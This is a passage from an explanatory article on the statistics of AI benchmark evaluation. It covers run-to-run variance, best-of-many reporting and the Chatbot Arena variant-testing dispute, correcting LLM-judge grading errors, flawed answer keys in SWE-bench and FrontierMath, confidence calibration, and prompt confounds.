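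A test with 1,250 different questions, each asked once, would have a standard error of 1.0 point. For a fixed number of answers, new questions therefore lower the standard error more than repeats do. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, with 400 answers and a between-item variance five times the within-item variance, asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than asking 10 questions forty times each. Repeats make sense when the benchmark has no more questions, or when a new question costs far more than another run. They are also the only way to improve an estimate of benchmark accuracy. For A, the standard error of that estimate falls from 1.3 points with one run to 0.6 with five.

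The same method can handle more than two sources of variation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, notes that agent rankings also change with the mix of task difficulties, the software environment and the judge that marks the answers. It recommends estimating how much of the variance comes from each such source, partly to find out whether an agent is better in general or only on certain tasks.

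### How much real scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation between runs by testing three open coding models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tried each model at two temperatures and in two scaffolds (a scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and feeds the results back to it). They ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and setting the temperature to 0 never reduced it. They emphasise the gap between the best and worst of ten runs, which ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. That gap would tend to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is more useful for comparison with other studies.

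These results also roughly indicate the within-item variance for agents. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a within-item variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. One of the agents with that standard deviation, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, so its total variance was about 0.23. About half of that came from inconsistency on individual tasks, compared with the 30% assumed for A. Ten runs give only an imprecise estimate of the variance, but the share is large enough that repeat runs would reduce the uncertainty in this agent's score more than in A's.

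Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation, detecting a true 2-point improvement 80% of the time takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. The calculation leaves out variation from the choice of tasks, so it applies only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark.

Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com propose reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) beside accuracy. The ICC is the variance between questions divided by the total variance, so for A it is 0.0944/0.1344, or 0.70. A value near 1 means the model gets the same questions right or wrong every time. They ran models up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that often require web searches and files, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents.

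On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 with web search scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. The within-item variance implied by these figures rose from about 0.04 to about 0.09, which suggests that GPT-5 was less consistent, although the paper describes the change as a large gain in consistency. GPT-4o failed nearly every task nearly every time, so its results varied little, and its ICC was low mainly because the tasks barely differed in difficulty for it. GPT-5 solved some tasks reliably and others only sometimes. Its ICC was higher because the differences between tasks grew proportionally more than the inconsistency within them.

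Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the ICC improves with it, but their FRAMES results are a good argument against that rule. GPT-4o scored 63.5% with an ICC of 0.74, and GPT-5 scored 77.3% with an ICC of 0.50, both using web search. After 64 runs, randomness in the answers contributes a standard error of only about half a point to each score, so it can't explain a gap of nearly 14 points on those 50 questions. GPT-5 was both less consistent and more accurate on them. Reporting the within-item variance, which the paper also recommends, would avoid confusing the two.

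Researchers met these problems earlier in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with rewards. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2018) reported difficulty reproducing the baseline results that papers compared new methods against. Agarwal and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that as benchmarks needed more computation, researchers had begun evaluating only a few runs per task.

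### Success on average, at least once, or every time

An evaluator who runs each item several times can report three success rates. Average success, often called pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt works. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts works, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If a model has a 0.8 chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 0.999, and its chance of succeeding in all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

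Average success is the right figure for someone who will try each task once and accept the result. Pass@k supports the claim that a model can sometimes do a task. It describes useful performance only if something, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests, can pick out the successful attempt. Pass^k is the right figure for someone who wants an agent to handle the same kind of refund every day without supervision.

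None of this follows from B's 80% alone. If B always gets the same 200 questions right and always fails the other 50, all three rates are 80%. If it instead has a 0.8 chance of getting each question right on any run, pass^5 is 33%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that the difference matters in practice because people can identify and deal with the tasks an agent always fails, but they can't do that when it fails on different tasks each time.

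To estimate the rates, evaluators run each item m times and count the successes. If an item succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the item contributes 56/252, or 0.22, to pass^5. Raising the observed 0.8 to the fifth power gives 0.33, but that shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky record raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. Bjarnason and colleagues used the counting method on their ten runs:

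| Agent | At least once in five | Average | Five out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on 88% of tasks and all five times on 0.5%. The two measured rates are much closer together, so it must solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never. Even so, five attempts would typically produce a mix of successes and failures on more than a third of the tasks.

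Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency across many more models, 15 in the published study (14 in an earlier version). They ran each task five times, using GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. Their twelve reliability metrics include measures of whether an agent copes with reworded instructions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its mistakes do. Another of the twelve, outcome consistency, takes the share of successful runs on each task, doubles it, subtracts 1 and squares the result. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. A model that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

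Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks with one scaffold each. Reasoning models also don't let users set the temperature, so the variation in their results comes from ordinary sampling as well as rounding. The team acknowledges that an early preprint misstated the outcome consistency calculation, so anyone quoting that figure should use the published version.

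### When human raters disagree

For some items, the score varies with who marks the answer. If ten people judge whether a chatbot's reply is offensive, six may say yes and four no. If only one of them is asked, the result depends on which one, much as the result of a model's single attempt depends on chance.

An evaluator with a fixed budget must choose between more items and more raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a simulator that Google researchers built to study this choice, using real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. The researchers varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and raters per item from 1 to 500. In each case, the simulator compared two models that it had made different and checked whether the difference was statistically significant.

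In the simulations, the best division between items and raters depended on the measure. For measuring how often a model matched the majority opinion, adding items generally helped more than adding raters, much as new questions help more than repeat runs. For capturing the range of opinion, adding raters helped more. A 6–4 split and a 9–1 split have the same majority label, and three raters per item would often be too few to distinguish them. Korn and Welty say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That advice fits capturing the range of opinion better than matching the majority. They also found that about 1,000 ratings in total could give highly reproducible results if divided well, though this finding comes from simulations of subjective judgements and may not hold for questions with a factual answer.

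### Publishing the best of many runs

Suppose a developer runs B ten times and publishes only the highest score. If the scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3.1 points, above the mean. Although no run was falsified and B hasn't improved, its reported score would rise from 80% to about 83%, nearly level with A's.

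| Runs to choose from | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Averaging ten runs would have reduced the random error, but reporting only the best one turns that error into a bias that grows with the number of runs. An ordinary confidence interval around the 83% wouldn't reveal this bias, because the formula is valid only if nobody looked at the scores before choosing which run to report.

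Developers rarely need to rerun an identical model to benefit from reporting only the best score. They can try ten prompts, ten scaffolds or ten checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and keep whichever scores highest. Some of its lead over the others may then be real. If the versions' true accuracies and the noise in their scores each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of ten versions will score about 4.4 points above the average version. On average, half of that lead is real improvement and half is luck.

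The remedy is to choose a version using one set of results and report its score from another. Rerunning it on the same questions removes the advantage of a lucky run. Using new questions also removes any advantage the version had because it happened to suit the old ones.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena became the best-known case of this problem in 2025. A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead to just over 51%.

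In April of that year, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and an entry called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which was not the version people could download, took second place. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the entry fell to fifth place when the site adjusted for the length and formatting of replies. The downloadable version later appeared in 32nd place, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

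Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Luck played at most a small part, because the rating belonged to a different model from the one Meta released. More votes would have made that rating more precise without showing how the released model performed.

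Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a broader complaint the same month in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies could test many unnamed variants on the site, see the ratings privately and publish only the best one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

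To show the effect in practice, the team submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated the gain from choosing the best of many variants, but the paper reports it inconsistently. The main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants, and a summary box gives about 100 points for 10.

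The operators, now called Arena, replied that the simulation had nothing to do with their site, because its result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. They estimated that the best of 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. They said that any company could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck in the votes. They also consider helping a company find its best model to be part of a benchmark's purpose.

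The operators are right about the simulation, and the 100-point figure isn't good evidence of how much anyone gained. Their answer to the experiment with identical copies is weaker. The objection is that a company could publish the 1069 rating and discard the 1052. The operators reply that the confidence intervals of the two ratings overlap, so nothing shows that the copies performed differently, but everyone already agrees that the copies were the same.

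A rough calculation narrows the gap between the two sides. The identical copies had 95% intervals of about 21 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that standard error, picking the best of 27 identical models would be expected to add about 21 points. The operators' figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. Either gain is a small change in the share of votes won, but it can change a model's rank where four models are within 17 points of each other.

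New votes reduce the bias only gradually. In their reply, the operators said that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, they planned to mark the rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. If the site pools old and new votes, an 11-point bias from the first 3,000 votes would still be about 6.6 points when the provisional mark was removed. Calculating the published rating from the new votes alone would remove the bias, but the interval would be wider at first.

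By April 2026 the rules were clearer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that all companies may test multiple variants before release. A model tested in private keeps a "preliminary" rating until it has enough new votes, though the policy doesn't specify the number. A company that wants a rating listed before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena keeps a public list of retired models.

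Singh and colleagues had asked for more. They wanted the site to publish the results of every variant, including those a company withdrew, and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. The 2026 policy does neither, and private test results still go only to the company. Readers of the leaderboard therefore can't tell whether a rating is the best of two variants or the best of 27, so they can't estimate how much of it is luck.

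## Miscalibrated graders, wrong answer keys and misleading confidence scores

Repeat runs and new votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on a score, but they don't remove grading mistakes. To find those, an evaluator has to calibrate the grader, which means comparing its grades with a trusted reference. A kitchen scale, for example, is miscalibrated if it shows 1,050 grams for a one-kilogram weight.

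AI researchers also use "calibration" to describe a model's stated confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. This is separate from whether its grader is accurate. A model could be perfectly calibrated even if a faulty grader misreported its score, or badly overconfident even if the grader made no mistakes.

### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

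Suppose the 250 questions call for written answers, which software can't match against a key, so a third language model marks them as correct or incorrect. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. The grader can make two kinds of mistake, so it needs two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Evaluators estimate both from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also marked.

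The answers that the grader accepts are a mixture of correct ones and wrong ones that slipped through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The right-hand side equals true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity). Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders.

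If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60, and it marks 84% of A's answers correct, A's true rate is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44/0.58, or about 76%. Out of 250 answers, A got about 190 right and 60 wrong. The grader accepted 186 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, for a total of 210, or 84%. The same formula turns B's 80% into 69%. A's lead grows from 4 points to about 7 because the grader accepted some of both models' wrong answers, and B had more of them.

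This grader agrees with the human markers on 222 of A's 250 answers, or 89%, yet it overstates A's score by 8 points. An overall agreement rate isn't enough to correct a score because it doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake. Agreement can also be much lower. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to predict people's preferences in about 55,000 chatbot comparisons, and the model matched the human choice 68.34% of the time.

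A grader's mistakes can make a model's raw score too high or too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel when the true rate equals (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 95% for the grader in the example. The raw score is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. In an example by Lee and colleagues, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7, which puts the point at 75%, so the same grader would overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one.

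### The correction widens the interval

Dividing by 0.58 magnifies the noise in the observed rate. Even if the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, A's standard error would rise from 2.3 points to 4.0. If the evaluator estimates those rates from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers that people marked, the rates are uncertain too, and the standard error rises to about 4.8 points. A's 95% interval then runs from roughly 66% to 85%. The interval around the raw score, 79.5% to 88.5%, is half as wide but does not include the 76%.

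Lee and colleagues checked this in simulations where they knew the true rate. They ran 10,000 simulated tests for each of 21 true rates, each with 1,000 machine-marked answers and 200 human-marked ones. At all but a few of these rates, the ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

If people can mark 200 answers, they could mark 200 of A's and ignore the machine, which would give a standard error of 3.0 points, better than the corrected 4.8. Machine marking is worthwhile when the grader is fairly accurate and can mark far more answers than people can. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when it beats the human marks alone. The condition implies that, even with unlimited machine-marked answers, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%. None of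 the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena data met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot replies, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it.

### Graders that treat models differently

Correcting the scores usually takes the least work if the evaluator measures the grader's error rates once and uses them for every model, but this can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. Suppose the evaluator measured the grader only on A's answers, where it rejects 60% of the mistakes. B's mistakes are more obvious, so the grader rejects 90% of them. B's score of 80% then corresponds to a true rate of (0.80 + 0.90 − 1)/0.88, or 79.5%. B got about 199 answers right and A got 190, but the evaluator, using A's error rates for both, reports that A leads by 7 points.

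A grader's error rates can differ between models if it responds to anything besides correctness. Lee and colleagues name length and style as likely influences and discuss extending the correction to allow for them. A grader may miss more mistakes from a model that writes long, polished replies than from one that answers in a line. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adds that model graders tend to give similar marks to everything and avoid the extreme categories. On a rating scale, this would hide differences between very good and adequate answers.

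Human marks are an imperfect reference for checking whether a grader favours long answers, because people share that preference, as the votes for the experimental Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena suggested. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that human ratings of conversation favour length and fluency, and that raters agree poorly on subjective qualities even when each item has many raters.

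Huang and colleagues had model graders rate emotional-support conversations on scales from 1 to 10. By their measure, the noise was 0.095 between two runs of the same grader and 1.439 between graders from different model families, about 15 times as much. An evaluator who reported only the spread from rerunning one grader would therefore miss most of the disagreement. Rewriting the instructions so that graders counted specific things reduced the disagreement between strong graders by 85% but barely helped a weak one.

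The team proposes trusting such ratings partly because five families of graders agree on the models' ranking. This agreement is useful evidence that the ranking doesn't come from one family's quirks, but all five could share a bias. On a set of real support conversations, the graders' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40, which according to the paper is no better than people's agreement with each other. Since neither the graders nor the human ratings are a strong reference, the low correlation doesn't show which of them is wrong.

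Huang and colleagues also warn against using a single grader trained alongside the model it marks, since it may favour answers that resemble its own. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides a small check by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points ahead, but Gemma 4 31B, a grader from its own family, put it 11.5 points behind, and the unrelated Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. The difference between the two graders is well within the noise, so this case gives no sign of family favouritism, though one pair of models can't settle the question.

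### Combining a few human marks with many machine marks

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption that a grader's error rates are the same for every model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues and lists eight studies that have since applied it to AI evaluation. The evaluator has the machine mark a large set of answers, has people mark a small random sample as well, and uses the sample to measure the machine's average error:

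estimate = machine average on the large set + average of (human mark − machine mark) on the small set

Suppose the machine marks 5,000 of A's answers and accepts 83%. On another 200 answers, it accepts 168 (84%) and people accept 152 (76%). The machine therefore accepts 8 percentage points too many on average, so the estimate for A is 83 − 8 = 75%. If the machine and people disagree on 22 of the 200 answers, the standard error of this estimate is 2.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the 200 human marks alone. Without the machine, people would have to mark about 330 answers to reach the same precision.

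A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator decide how much weight to give the machine:

estimate = human average on the small set + λ × (machine average on the large set − machine average on the small set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the machine grader. The evaluator picks the value that gives the smallest variance, about 0.8 in this example. If the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the best weight is 0, and the evaluator still has a sound estimate from the human marks. The Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by zero in that case.

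The drawback is that people must mark a representative sample of every model's answers. If someone filled it with difficult cases to study the grader's mistakes, A's accuracy would be lower in the sample than on the full set. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates are then biased, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Most of these methods also assume that nobody used earlier results to choose which answers or models to compare next.

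Fiedler tested both methods on MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives the true gap. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine marks | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
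| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction made an already wrong estimate much worse. Fiedler's warning signs would have revealed the problem. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ put the correct model ahead but overstated the lead threefold, and its interval excluded the true value.

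The mathematics results are more worrying because the warning signs looked acceptable. J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. So an evaluator comparing models with close scores, such as A and B, should pay for human marks on both. Some subjects may need human marks anyway. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts replacing human raters with LLM judges in low-stakes settings where the quality being rated is well defined, but says that expert ratings remain the standard in areas such as safety assessment and mental health.

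### Wrong answer keys and broken tests

Automatically marked benchmarks have the same problem when the answer key is wrong or a software test checks the wrong thing. If the key has the wrong answer to a question, the benchmark rejects every correct reply to it, which lowers sensitivity. Sensitivity also falls when the marking software fails to find a correct answer in a model's reply.

Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. If 10 of a benchmark's 250 questions have wrong keys, even a perfect model will score 96%. Those 10 questions are at most 8% of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but they could be a quarter of the failures of a model that scores 84%. When scores on a benchmark stop rising, flawed questions may account for more of the remaining failures than the models' own mistakes.

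OpenAI suspected this of the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

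- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a specific implementation detail. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous problems.

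The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks audited. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the auditors did not examine the other 362. Because the audit started from tasks that o3 often failed, it was good at finding tests that reject correct work but could hardly find tests that accept bad work. The audit also found signs that models had seen some of the tasks in training, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

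OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. It reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra (2026) dates to July 2026 in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. The audit covered the 731 tasks in the benchmark's public split, and an automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

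| Benchmark | Tasks or problems | Closely reviewed | Faulty | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public split | 731 | 286 | 200 or 249 | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Models can still pass broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the public split, or about 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so by their count the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. A model may guess an unstated requirement or remember it from training. Some faults also made tasks easier, because the tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

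OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in blaming the test for their failures, so outside checks are valuable. A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole benchmark and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two estimates are higher, but they also count tasks whose tests were too lenient. Without those, they fall to about 23% and 25%. OpenAI's figures are hard to verify in detail because, as Ganhotra points out, the company didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks. This also means outsiders can't use those verdicts to rescore a model on the sound tasks alone.

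Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, repaired its FrontierMath benchmark in 2026. In May, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the team corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three easier tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest. The changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, and the new version has 338.

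Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version of the benchmark, while the ranking of models stayed similar. This would happen if most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong for all models alike. The old scores were probably still adequate for choosing between two models, but they understated how close AI had come to expert mathematics.

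### A model's stated confidence

In some evaluations, the model states how confident it is in each answer. The five invented forecasts show that the two usual measures of that confidence can conflict. The last column is for a model that gives the same five answers but always states a confidence of 0.6, its average success rate.

| Question | Stated confidence | Answer | Squared error | Squared error if it always states 0.6 |
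|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.128 | 0.240 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The model that varies its confidence scores 0.128, compared with 0.240 for the other model.

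Expected calibration error groups forecasts with similar confidence into bins. The gap in each bin is the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers, and the error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The two forecasts of 0.9 were both right, so their gap is 0.1. The two forecasts of 0.7 were right half the time, so their gap is 0.2. The forecast of 0.2 was wrong, so its gap is also 0.2. The error is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. The model that always states 0.6 has one bin and was right 60% of the time, so its error is zero.

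The constant forecast is perfect by this measure, although it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The result also depends on the bins. With only two bins, split at 0.5, the first model's error would halve to 0.08 even if its forecasts stayed the same.

The Brier score rewards a model for stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the model states p, its expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The second term depends on the questions and the model's ability, so a model can get a low Brier score by being right very often as well as by giving lower confidence to answers that are more likely to be wrong. Always forecasting the average success rate a gives a score of a(1 − a), which is a useful baseline. For A, at 84%, the baseline is 0.134.

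ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The model had to give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, did the same. In this selection of the results, the fourth column is the a(1 − a) comparison, calculated from each accuracy.

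| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
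| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on the Brier score, but Gemini's score was partly due to answering more questions correctly. Opus improved on its constant forecast by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040. The volunteer improved by 0.103, more than any model. The paper counts the two leading models as beating the volunteer, but the margin of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between their own runs.

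ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, which would score 0.1875. That comparison is harsher than it sounds. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets a fairly good Brier score because the failures are so predictable. Claude Opus 4.1 missed that mark, yet its confidence carried more information than a constant forecast of its own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed both comparisons by a wide margin. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether it was right.

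On the questions about unknowable facts, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence, as they should for a pure guess, but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence. It may instead mean that the answer options hinted at the correct answer, although the volunteer got only 28% of the questions right. Outsiders can't check because the questions are private. The results also come from only one way of asking, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that a stated probability may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

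Measuring confidence also requires an accurate grader. Suppose model A is right on 76% of its answers and states 76% confidence on average. The lenient grader from the earlier example marks 84% of them correct, so A appears underconfident by 8 points. Tests that reject correct answers, as many in SWE-bench Verified did, would make the same model look overconfident.

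## Test settings that change the score

A faulty grader distorts a score after the model has answered. Other parts of the harness affect what the model writes or which part of its reply reaches the grader. These can be confounds, which are factors other than the models' ability that differ between the two sides of a comparison and change the score. If A's developer gives A an hour for each task and B's developer gives B ten minutes, the gap between 84% and 80% reflects the difference in time limits as well as any difference between the models.

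A confound is a systematic error, so more data only narrows the interval around the wrong difference. If A and B are equally good and A's lead comes entirely from the better software it runs with, a test with 2,500 questions would give a lead of 4 ± 1.4 points, an interval that excludes the true difference of zero.

A setting can also favour one model when it is the same for both. The cut-off in the earlier example applied to both A and B, but only B lost answers to it, 15 in all, because B writes more. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the setting depends on the model. Matching the settings removes the unfairness of different time limits, but it does not remove an interaction.

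### Prompts and worked examples

Evaluators rarely use the same prompt, even for a simple multiple-choice test. Epoch AI compared the code that four popular evaluation libraries use for GPQA-Diamond and found different instructions in each, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. It then tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got average scores ranging from 74% to 80%.

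The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported that range as an effect of the configuration. But Epoch AI had said that the differences were not statistically significant on a test of 198 questions, and that it saw similar variation without changing the implementation. Evaluators need to rule out noise before attributing a score difference to either a setting or a model.

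Many prompts include a few solved examples before the real question, and the order of those examples can change the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) put the same five examples in five different orders before 1,000 MMLU questions. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, a difference that noise can't explain. The examples' original order gave the lowest score.

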